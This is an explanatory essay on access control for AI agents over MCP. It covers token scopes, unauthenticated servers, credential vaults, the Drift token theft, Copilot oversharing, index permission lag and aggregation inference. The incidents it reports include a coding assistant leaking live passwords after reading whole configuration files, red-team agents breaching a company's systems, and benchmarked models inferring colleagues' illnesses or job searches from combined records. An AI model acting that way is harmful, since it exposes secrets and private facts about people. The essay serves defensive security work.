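A scope is a label on a token that names a broad kind of permitted access, such as reading files. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the MCP server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client can then request a new token with more access, a process known in MCP as step-up authorization. The authorization server may ask Ana to approve the added access. Starting with little access and adding more when a call requires it follows the principle of least privilege.

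But clients keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones. Suppose Ana's agent starts with permission to read customer records. It adds permission to edit when she asks it to correct a phone number, and permission to export when she asks for a spreadsheet. When she later asks a simple question about one customer, the agent looks up the answer with a token that also lets it edit and export records.

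The Model Context Protocol recommends keeping the earlier scopes so that the client doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. Tabata connects this to long-running work, where an agent may need more privileges as it learns more. That is a good reason to keep scopes during one long task, but not across a week of unrelated questions. Because the step-up process only adds scopes, a company could prevent them from building up by discarding the token when a task ends and starting the next task with a minimal one. Authorization servers may also issue fewer scopes than the client requested.

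The first token a client gets can already be too broad. If the server's refusal doesn't say which scopes the call needs, the client requests every scope the server publishes. *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose client rarely knows which scopes matter, and the user can decide on the approval page. But it also warns that users give up on approval pages with too many permissions, and it lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Requesting every published scope is therefore reasonable only if servers publish short lists.

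Consent also gets out of date. As Dissanayaka notes, OAuth records the user's approval once, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user didn't expect. Ana might approve access to support tickets because she wants to find unhappy customers. The same approval would let the agent search those tickets next month for complaints about one of her colleagues.

A saved approval can give access to a program the user never approved. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared ID. Once Ana has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its approval page when a malicious client requests access through the same server. MCP therefore requires such a server to record which clients each user has approved, and to get the user's approval for any new client before contacting the outside service.

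### Servers that skip the process

Authorization is optional in MCP. Under the specification, remote servers that support it should follow the OAuth process, but a developer can publish a server that accepts calls from anybody. Local servers, which run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the agent's software, should not use OAuth and should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Such a credential could be a permanent key with whatever access its creator gave it, and the user might never see an approval page.

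*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) is the broadest survey of how remote servers handle authentication, covering 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. With a static key, the server may be unable to identify the person behind a call.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), published three months later, reports that 380 of the 414 servers its researchers audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the May study. The two studies used different samples, so the gap doesn't mean practice got worse over the summer. In some servers that the August researchers reported as vulnerable, the static tokens were empty or easy to predict, so they gave little more protection than no token. Across a wider group of 640 servers, the researchers counted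 687 tools that offered system command execution without requiring a credential.

Some open servers may be harmless because they offer only public information, such as product manuals. But the May researchers examined a random selection and found some that expose private data. Neither study covers servers that only a company's own staff can reach, so the figures don't measure how well a typical company protects its customer database. They do show that a developer who connects an agent to an MCP server can't assume that the server checks credentials.

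### Letting the company decide

Ordinarily, Ana has to approve each server herself. A company with thousands of employees and dozens of servers may not want each employee making that decision. When Ana leaves the company, somebody also has to cancel her access on every service. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the central service that handles staff logins.

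Ana logs in to the agent with her company account, and the client receives a signed statement of who she is. When the agent needs the customer database, the client sends this statement to the identity provider and uses token exchange to request a second one, an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as whether regional managers may use that database, and either denies the request or issues the ID-JAG. The client then sends the ID-JAG to the database's authorization server, which validates it and issues an ordinary access token.

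The ID-JAG does not itself give access to the data. Archestra, which sells software for managing MCP, explains that the ID-JAG must identify the client, the MCP server and the authorization server that will receive it. These details prevent another program from using it for a different purpose.

The extension has been stable since 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026). InfoQ (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta among its adopters. Administrators can grant or cancel access in one place, which is a large improvement over relying on each employee to do it. The extension's documentation says cancellation takes effect immediately, but a token already in use may keep working. A server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept the token until it expires, so short token lifetimes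 still matter.

Anthropic explains that in Claude, a connection becomes available once an administrator enables it. Without an approval page, Ana doesn't have to approve requests she doesn't understand, but she also loses a chance to notice that her sales agent is connecting to personnel records, so the administrator has to notice instead.

### What "read customers" leaves out

The identity provider may authorize Ana to use the customer database and issue a "read customers" scope. That scope can't limit her to 120 accounts, allow renewal dates but exclude negotiated discounts, or stop a query after 500 rows. It also doesn't record that she wanted the data to find customers who might leave.

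The company could create narrower scopes, but their number grows quickly. With 50 sales managers, four sets of columns and two permitted actions, it would need 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 scopes, one for each combination. Somebody would have to update them whenever an account moved to another manager. MCP allows a server to set the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so the customer server could require a special scope for any query of more than 1,000 rows. That works for a few broad distinctions but not for 40,000 separate accounts.

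*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), replaces the label with a structured description. In one of its examples, a program asks for permission to pay 123.50 euros to a named merchant, where a scope might have said only "payments". A request for Ana's question could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "customer_records",
  "actions": ["read"],
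  "sales_manager": "ana",
  "fields": ["name", "renewal_date", "account_owner"],
  "max_rows": 120
}
```

The standard requires only the "type" field. It suggests some other common fields, such as "actions", and whoever defines the type chooses the rest. The client, the authorization server and the customer database therefore have to agree on what "sales_manager" means, and the database has to enforce it. The standards behind MCP's authorization specification do not include rich authorization requests, so a company that wanted them would have to add support itself.

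Somebody also has to fill in the fields before the agent starts work. That is easy for "sales_manager", because the company knows which accounts are Ana's. It is harder for "fields", because the right columns depend on the question. Choosing them in advance is hard for the same reason as writing an exact list of tools for each task. Some limits are easier to apply when the call runs, because its argument values are known by then.

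For Ana's 120 accounts, row-level security may be simpler than either approach. A plain "read customers" token is then enough, provided that it identifies Ana to the database as the user. The server should always make a further check of its own, because *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as another common mistake.

### Keeping keys away from the model

Even a carefully limited token can leak. The security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in public code that developers posted to GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* but caution that it doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked.

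Secrets can end up in more places when an agent is involved. If a user pastes a key into a chat, copies may remain in the conversation history, the logs, the agent's memory and any code it writes. An agent can also find secrets on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports that a coding assistant leaked live passwords and access tokens for a personnel system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

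A credential vault lets the model use a connection without having the credential in its context. The model's request names the connection, such as "customer database". Ordinary code that the model can't access then adds the credential, but only if the request is going to the right address.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their own company's vault. They ran a fixed set of 16 checks inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, and wrote down the expected result of each check in advance. One experiment used a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics, and the other used one to GitHub.

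GitHub accepted a request and recognized the account, although the code that sent it contained no credential. The researchers then looked for the credential where a program might find it. It wasn't in the sandbox's 20 environment settings or in the program's own copy of the request, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. It also didn't appear in the replies from three services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

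But the request to FRED failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a different part of the request from the one FRED required. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a connection fault, not a security failure, since nothing leaked. Still, only the GitHub experiment shows the agent's code using a working credential without seeing it. Sixteen checks on two connections also give little evidence of how often the vault might fail. The researchers didn't have an agent actively try to obtain the keys, and they consider a test with planted instructions the most valuable next step.

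They also used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. That difference is plausible even if the exact scores are off. If the vault holds a service account's key, Ana's agent can't reveal the key, but it can still ask the database for 40,000 accounts.

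Some agents' sandboxes contain credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes two flaws in a software kit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. The kit didn't check the names of add-on packages strictly enough, so a malicious name could run commands inside the sandbox. If the customer had given the sandbox access to other Amazon services, those commands could obtain its temporary credentials, though an attacker could do only what those credentials allowed. Amazon issued a fix in April 2026, but the researcher who had found the flaw got around it. A second fix, in July, made the software treat the whole name as plain text.

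### When somebody steals the tokens

A vault also puts many credentials in one place, so a single theft can do serious harm. In 2025, for example, thieves stole tokens belonging to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. These customers had connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, which many businesses use as their customer database.

Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account months before anyone lost customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that they had access between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections. According to CyberScoop, when Salesloft published this account, it had not explained why the tokens were stored there.

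From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

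The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't have to mislead the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce, and rules inside Drift about what its model should do could not have stopped them. Checking the token audience would not have helped either, because the thieves used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection, since the thieves also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The thieves lost access on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the access and refresh tokens.

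The thieves queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. A token with permission to read only one of these would have exposed less. Support cases were especially useful to someone looking for passwords, because customers and staff sometimes write them there. A single support ticket at Ana's company could contain credentials for another system, even if the company considers its tickets less sensitive than its personnel records.

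Exposure also depended on what each customer had connected to Drift. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to enter a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts that someone had connected to Drift were at risk, not other accounts at the same company. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce data.

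The security startup Cathedral announced that in October 2026 its AI agents entered some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours by exploiting connected third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

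Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or its models' trained parameters. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not disclosed all its testing, while Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

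Neither the vendors' names nor the details of the flaws were public when Chowdhary wrote, so it isn't clear whether the agents used stolen tokens, or whether narrower tokens would have kept the agents out of the salary data. Ana's company would face the same uncertainty with any outside vendor that held a key to its customer database. Although the company can't inspect how the vendor stores the key, it can decide how many of the 40,000 accounts the key can access.

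## Old permissions that were too wide, and answers shown to the wrong people

Suppose Ana's company protects its keys and gives the agent delegated access, so every system applies Ana's own permissions to every call. The agent can still show her things that nobody meant her to see, because some of those permissions are mistakes. Even when she is allowed to see an answer, the agent can give it to her in a place where people without her permissions will read it.

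### Files that were only hard to find

Suppose that in 2023 a personnel manager saved a spreadsheet of planned job cuts in a shared folder. He gave the whole company access because that was quicker than listing the six people who needed it. The spreadsheet also lists each account manager's customers. Ana could have opened it at any time, but she didn't know it existed. When she asks who looks after the customers likely to leave, the agent searches everything she can open and finds that the spreadsheet closely matches her question. In its answer, the agent also tells her that a colleague will lose his job in March.

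This problem is usually called oversharing. Microsoft calls it one of the most common risks for organizations that deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches and summarizes a company's emails, documents and chats. Copilot shows people what they already have permission to open, including anything a colleague shared too broadly. Microsoft lists sharing with the built-in group "everyone except external users" as one cause. An employee can select this group quickly and then forget about it.

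*Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes permissions at Copilot's launch in March 2023 as "an unmanaged jungle", with companies relying on obscurity for security. Companies now have better tools for fixing permissions, but more than 30 million people have paid Copilot licences, so many more people can search anything that is still shared too widely.

It is hard to say how much data a typical company overshares. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) cites a finding by the security company Elastica that about 23% of documents in cloud storage were open to all employees, to outside partners or to the public. Of these, 12% held confidential or regulated data. That is about 2.8% of all documents (0.23 × 0.12), or nearly 28,000 files in a company with a million. The figures are good evidence that oversharing was a problem before agents, but they are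 at least nine years old and come from a company that sold cloud security software, so they are poor evidence of how large the problem is today.

The proper fix is to narrow the permissions, and Microsoft recommends doing this in phases as a company introduces Copilot. The work is slow because somebody has to decide who still needs each folder. An NHS policy asks British health service staff to make sure they can access only the files their role requires. Ana couldn't check her access to the job-cuts spreadsheet without finding it first.

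### The labels that Copilot ignored

Companies can also label a document or email as confidential and stop the assistant from using it. In Microsoft 365, administrators do this with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes items with a certain label from Copilot's processing. Under the NHS policy, Copilot can access everything a user may view except items labelled "Official Sensitive".

In early 2026 this kind of exclusion failed for some emails. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for Copilot picking up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had confidential labels. Customers had first reported the fault on 21 January. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix to its servers, and it expected to finish the repair by 24 February.

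ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". That is probably true, since the user had written the emails and could open them in Outlook. But the companies had written their rules to keep the text away from Copilot entirely, and a user can easily paste a summary into a shared document that has no label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages. TechInformed found that public copies of the notices left out when the defect first appeared and how many organizations and emails it affected.

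Microsoft 365 for IT Pros remarks that Sent Items should have been easy to test, because confidential messages routinely end up there. After the fix arrived, the site's writer sent a labelled message about an invented project and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The rule was working, but the reply still confirmed that a confidential message about the project existed.

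The same website recommends a second measure, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files.) The setting doesn't narrow anyone's permissions, so it only hides the files again. A different agent that reads the SharePoint site directly could still find the job-cuts spreadsheet.

Administrators also cannot assume that a new rule takes effect the day they write it. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, describes long delays before new rules worked in testing, including one that stops Copilot from using external email.

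### Permissions copied into a search index

Permissions can lag in the same way. An agent can't read every file in the company each time somebody asks a question, so it usually searches an index, a prepared copy of the text that a program can look through quickly. The index has to take account of who may see each document. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes an arrangement that copies some of this information in advance and looks up the rest:

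1. When the service indexes a document, it stores the text along with the list of users and groups who may read it.
2. When Ana asks a question, the agent's software sends a token that identifies her, and the service looks up which groups she belongs to.
3. The service adds a filter to the search, so that it returns only documents whose stored list includes Ana or one of her groups.

Suppose the index copies changes every night at 2:00. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the owner of a file about a customer's legal dispute removes Ana's name from its list of readers. At 15:00 she asks the agent about that customer. The index still lists her as a reader, so the agent summarizes the dispute for her, although SharePoint would refuse to open the file for her. The index stays out of date for 16 hours, until the next update at 2:00. If the company had instead removed Ana from a group that could read the file,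 the lookup in the second step would have excluded her almost at once, apart from any caching delay.

An index can follow its sources much more closely than that. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured an average delay of 0.9 seconds between a change at the source and the index update, in a system that checked for changes every two seconds. The experiment covered content changes. Permission changes may take longer, because removing one group from a top-level folder can alter the access lists for thousands of files beneath it.

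| Method | What can be out of date | Speed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy document permissions and group members into the index | Both, until the next update | Fastest | People keep seeing files after losing access |
| Copy document permissions, look up groups when the user asks | The document's own list | One extra lookup per question | The search stops if the group lookup is unavailable |
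| Ask the source system about each result | Nothing, at the moment of the check | Slowest, especially with many results | Results go missing if the source is unavailable |

The Azure service returns an error if it can't check permissions, rather than a partly filtered list, which is inconvenient but safe. Other weaknesses are harder to notice. The service supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file but only 32 for a file in one of Microsoft's other storage systems, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce entries beyond the limit. Before November 2025, some preview versions also returned every document when an application used a service key and sent no user token, so a developer who forgot the token could have opened the whole index to every user. The service now withholds restricted documents when the token is missing.

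A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping the documents, their permissions and the searchable text in one database. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared this design with a separate index filtered by the application's code. The separate index leaked data in two of 1,000 simulated queries, and the single database leaked none. The simulation deliberately included typical filter bugs, so the result is weak evidence of how often such bugs occur, but it shows the advantage of a filter that doesn't depend on the application.

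Some systems fetch the best matches first, then remove the ones the user isn't allowed to see. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites an experiment in which this order exposed unauthorized material in 86.1% of queries. It can also leave useful documents out of the answer. If Ana isn't allowed to read 18 of the 20 best matches, she gets only two results, even if another 50 documents she is allowed to read would have been useful.

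*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) gives a formal version of what a fresh permission check should achieve. For a tool call, it can be written as

Revoke ≺ TryAdmit ⟹ no new acceptance,

where ≺ means "happens before". If the company withdraws a permission before the agent tries to use it, the attempt must fail. A search over the nightly index breaks the equivalent rule for 16 hours. A second condition covers changes to the data. Suppose the agent gets approval to read version 7 of a file, and somebody then adds a page about an employee's illness. Nobody has revoked the approval, but it was for a version without that page, so the agent needs a new one.

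For Ana's question, the agent could use the copied permissions to narrow the search, then ask the source systems whether she can still open the 20 or so passages it is about to give the model. That takes about 20 checks instead of thousands and closes the 16-hour gap. Ana might still miss a file she gained access to this morning, but that is only an inconvenience and exposes no data. The agent's memory needs a similar check, since it may hold facts from files she can no longer open. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) argues for checking whether a remembered record is still valid at the moment the agent reads it.

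### Answers that several people read

If Ana asks her question in a Slack channel, the agent applies her permissions and posts the result for everyone there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The chief is allowed to see salaries, so the agent can fetch them and post them where the whole channel can read them. OAuth was designed for a program acting for one person, and it has no standard way for an agent to limit an answer to data that every reader is allowed to see.

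The strict solution is to post only what every reader may see. If P(Ana) is the set of accounts that Ana may see, the safe set for a channel with two colleagues is the intersection P(Ana) ∩ P(Ben) ∩ P(Chloe). Suppose Ben manages the neighbouring region and may see 18 of Ana's accounts, because those customers have offices in both. Chloe runs a trial of a new product, and only two of those 18 customers are taking part. Of Ana's 120 accounts, 12 are likely to leave. If they are spread evenly, the answer shrinks like this:

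| Readers | Accounts they may all see | Average number likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 12 |
| Ana and Ben | 18 | 1.8 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 2 | 0.2 |

The chance that neither of the last two accounts is on Ana's list is 108/120 × 107/119, or about 81%. So with two colleagues in the channel, the agent would usually have nothing to post. The size of the group matters less than how much its members' permissions overlap. Adding a finance director who is allowed to see all 40,000 accounts would remove nothing from the answer, but adding a contractor who is allowed to see none would remove everything.

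Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, argues for working out the intersection before the agent fetches anything. The salary data then never reaches the model, so no filter has to remove it from the answer. Kolhe leads work on AI agents at Okta, which sells software of this kind. The four security flaws in the article are weak evidence for the rule, because none was an ordinary answer shown to the wrong colleagues. Three involved planted instructions, and the fourth let an attacker impersonate a user.

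*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence by applying the rule to an agent's memory. Each remembered item has a list of the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the item later only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list, or on another list that somebody has explicitly approved for the item. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public items. Adding someone to the conversation can therefore remove items from what the agent may use, but can't add any.

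In 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden item reached the model, whereas a search by relevance alone put forbidden items in 82% of the contexts it assembled. The first result follows largely from the design, provided that the software identifies everyone correctly. Liu was more interested in whether the rule made the agent miss useful facts. Instead, the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared in the top five results was 30 percentage points higher than with the unrestricted search, because forbidden items no longer took up places. But this measure counts only facts that the whole group may see, so it leaves out the 12 accounts that Ana loses by asking her question in front of Ben and Chloe.

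A company could instead let the model see everything and decide what to tell each person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as gatekeepers for sensitive information that only some users were allowed to have. Some of the simulated users lied about their authority. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorized users, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3 came closest to doing both, with 98.1 and 92.9. Several models also got worse as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A busy Slack channel may go well past ten rounds, which is a good reason to enforce access rules outside the model.

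The strict rule has drawbacks besides empty answers. The agent's software has to identify everyone in the channel and check their permissions in every system the agent uses. The rule also stops the agent from doing things that people sensibly do every day. If Ana wants Ben's help with a customer, she can type the customer's name into the channel herself, but her agent can't. An empty answer could also mislead Ana into thinking that none of her customers are likely to leave.

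*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) sets out three responses to a request that is only partly allowed: refuse it, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. An explanation such as "I left out ten accounts that Ben may not see" can itself leak, because it reveals information about Ana's customers and Ben's permissions to everyone in the channel. The agent could avoid this by adding the same note to every answer in a shared channel, whether or not it had left anything out, and offering Ana the full list in private. *Harness-MU* (2026) goes further and plans a separate response for each user. The system tells the model who is authorized and instructs it not to tell a refused user who does have access.

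Microsoft chose nearly the opposite approach for Copilot Notebooks, which collect files and notes for a project. *Overview of Copilot Pages and Copilot Notebooks permissions* explains that sharing a notebook also gives the recipients access to the files it refers to, if the system can update those files' permissions. Each person's chats stay private. This suits Ana and Ben if they have agreed to work on a customer together. But they may keep that access after the project ends, and in a few years those files could be as overshared as the job-cuts spreadsheet. Liu's system allows a narrower exception. Somebody can approve one item for a named set of people, but the approval doesn't cover summaries the agent later makes from it.

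Ana could make that kind of exception for a customer she wants to discuss with Ben, if the company lets her share the account. For salaries and sick leave, the company would do better to keep the strict rule, since a wrong disclosure does far more harm than an empty answer. Even then, checking who is in the channel today may not be enough, because Slack channels can keep old messages and somebody who joins in June may be able to read an answer from March. The agent could post a link instead of the list, and run the question again under the permissions of whoever opens it.

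## Permitted facts that reveal something forbidden when combined

Suppose Ana asks her question in private and passes every system's access check for the records the agent fetches. The staff directory lists Daniel as the contact for four of the customers likely to leave. According to a support ticket, a colleague is covering for him until June. His shared calendar shows an appointment every Tuesday morning at the address of a cancer clinic. Ana would learn very little from any one of these records. The agent combines them and tells her that nobody has called the customers because Daniel is probably having treatment for cancer.

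The agent makes permitted reads d₁, …, dₙ for Ana and combines them into a result r = f(d₁, …, dₙ). Permissions determine whether Ana may have each d, but not whether she may have r. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) calls this problem aggregation inference.

### Averages that give away a salary

Researchers were studying this problem by the 1970s, long before AI agents, in statistical databases such as census records. The owners of these databases want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about any individual.

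Suppose a company lets managers ask for average pay but not for anyone's salary. Average pay is 52,000 euros for Daniel's team of six and 50,000 for the other five. The six together earn 6 × 52,000 = 312,000, and the five earn 5 × 50,000 = 250,000, so Daniel earns 62,000. Rounding both averages to the nearest thousand wouldn't help much, because a manager could still work out that he earns between 56,500 and 67,500.

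Refusing questions about small groups is not enough to prevent this. A minimum of five people would allow both of these averages, and even a minimum of 100 would fail. If all 401 employees earn 48,034.91 on average, and the 400 without Daniel earn 48,000.00, the same subtraction gives his salary to within about a euro. The subtraction works because the groups differ by one person, and a minimum group size doesn't prevent that because it is checked for each question separately.

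The company could instead compare each question with everything it has already answered. It would then have to track the answers given to all managers together, because Ana might get one average and Ben the other. A manager can also ask both questions without trying to learn anyone's pay. If Daniel joined the team in April, anyone who saw the March and April averages could work out his pay.

Data agents have the same weakness. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes an agent that answers two questions about taxes. Neither question breaks the agent's rules, but the difference between the two answers is one taxpayer's exact figure.

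### The mosaic argument

Governments make a similar argument about secrets. Under the "mosaic" theory, combining unclassified facts can reveal something classified, so an agency may refuse to release even a fact that looks harmless. Recent papers on agents often trace the idea to David Pozen's 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article on national security and the US Freedom of Information Act.

The mosaic argument is hard to limit because almost any fact could reveal something forbidden when combined with certain others. Applied strictly, it would justify withholding nearly everything, including the staff directory at Ana's company.

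Statistical databases allow a more precise analysis because the formula behind each answer is known. For example, a mathematician can calculate how much a set of averages reveals about one person and how much random error would hide it.

### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much any published answer can depend on one person's record. Let D be the pay database, D′ the same database without Daniel's record, and M a procedure that answers a question with some random noise added. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

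Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, Daniel's record can make any answer at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.72. The guarantee holds even for a manager who already knows everybody else's salary, which is exactly the knowledge that the subtraction relies on.

Adding noise makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. Suppose nobody earns more than 100,000 euros, and the system adds noise to the pay total before dividing by the number of people. Daniel's record can change the total by up to 100,000, so at ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with an average size of 100,000. That shifts the average pay of 400 people by about 250 euros, which hardly matters, but it shifts the average for a team of six by almost 17,000. A manager who subtracted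 the two noisy team totals would learn almost nothing about Daniel, but the team's average would also be too inaccurate for an honest manager to use.

Each answer also adds to the privacy loss, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 use as much of the privacy budget as one answer at ε = 1. When the budget runs out, the system has to stop answering or weaken its privacy guarantee. An agent that explores and retries would use up a budget quickly, and Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for privacy loss across a whole session as an open problem. They also describe methods in which the analyst states how accurate the answer must be and the system uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to reach that accuracy.

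None of this would have protected Daniel's diagnosis. Ana asked for the names of customers and colleagues, and a list with some random names mixed in would be useless to her.

### When a language model does the combining

A curious manager could always have worked out Daniel's illness, but she would have had to think of it, open three systems and compare the records. With an agent, this takes almost no effort, because the agent may already have retrieved all three records for a legitimate reason. The agent also replaces the formula with a language model. Nobody can write down f for a model, or list in advance which records it will read, so nobody can calculate how much noise to add.

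Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, measured how often models state such conclusions when nobody is attacking them. In their example, an agent preparing an expense report reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and the user's web search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

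The researchers built 1,000 tasks around sensitive conclusions that could be drawn only by combining results from several tools. Each task offered six tools, and the agent needed two to five of them. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of them. The leak rate rose with the number of sources containing the clues, from 78.7% with two sources to 93.4% with five.

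Cutting excess tool calls would not have solved this. When Qiao and colleagues gave two of the models only the tools they needed, the leakage rate was 85.5%, compared with 85.9% with all six tools. Telling four models to include only what the task required lowered their average rate from 89.4% to 87.1%. When the models reasoned before answering, the same instruction lowered the rate from 81.4% to 69.8%. Special training cut one model's rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks.

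For each task, the researchers started with the secret and put a clue to it in every result the agent had to read. The 88.6% figure therefore doesn't show how often ordinary office work produces such a conclusion, but it suggests that models seldom avoid the forbidden conclusion once they have the clues.

### Splitting the data among several agents

Splitting data among several agents does not necessarily stop a user from combining permitted facts to learn something forbidden. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this arrangement. In one of its examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his heart at home.

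The team wrote 119 scenarios covering both harmful and harmless combinations. A Qwen3-32B model played the questioner. The researchers gave it a correct plan for each scenario, so the results approximate what a well-prepared snoop could achieve. The agents holding the data ran on one of three models and used several defences, two of which the team proposed:

- With the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and wants, and refuses if its answer would help complete a sensitive picture.
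- With the consensus defence, the agents share their records of past questions and answers, then vote. A single vote to refuse is enough.

The baseline in this table is an agent that reasons step by step about its own data only.

| Model | Defence | Harmful combinations blocked | Harmless combinations completed | Both correct in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
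| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

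Theory of mind blocked more of the harmful combinations on every model, but it also refused more of the harmless ones. Consensus blocked slightly fewer harmful combinations and allowed more harmless ones. Even in the best result in the table, 61.8%, the agents got one or both halves of the pair wrong in almost two out of five cases.

Consensus did not strike the best balance on every model, although Patil and colleagues conclude that it is the best-balanced defence. On Qwen3-32B, a simpler defence in which one agent voted several times on its own answer blocked 97.1% of harmful combinations and got both halves right in 57.4% of pairs. On GPT-5, theory of mind got both halves right slightly more often than consensus did.

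Consensus also resembles the company that compares every pay question with all its earlier answers, and has a similar drawback. The agents have to pool their records, so the shared history can contain the combination of facts that splitting the data was supposed to prevent. The company would have to guard that history as carefully as its most sensitive database.

### Links between records and between conversations

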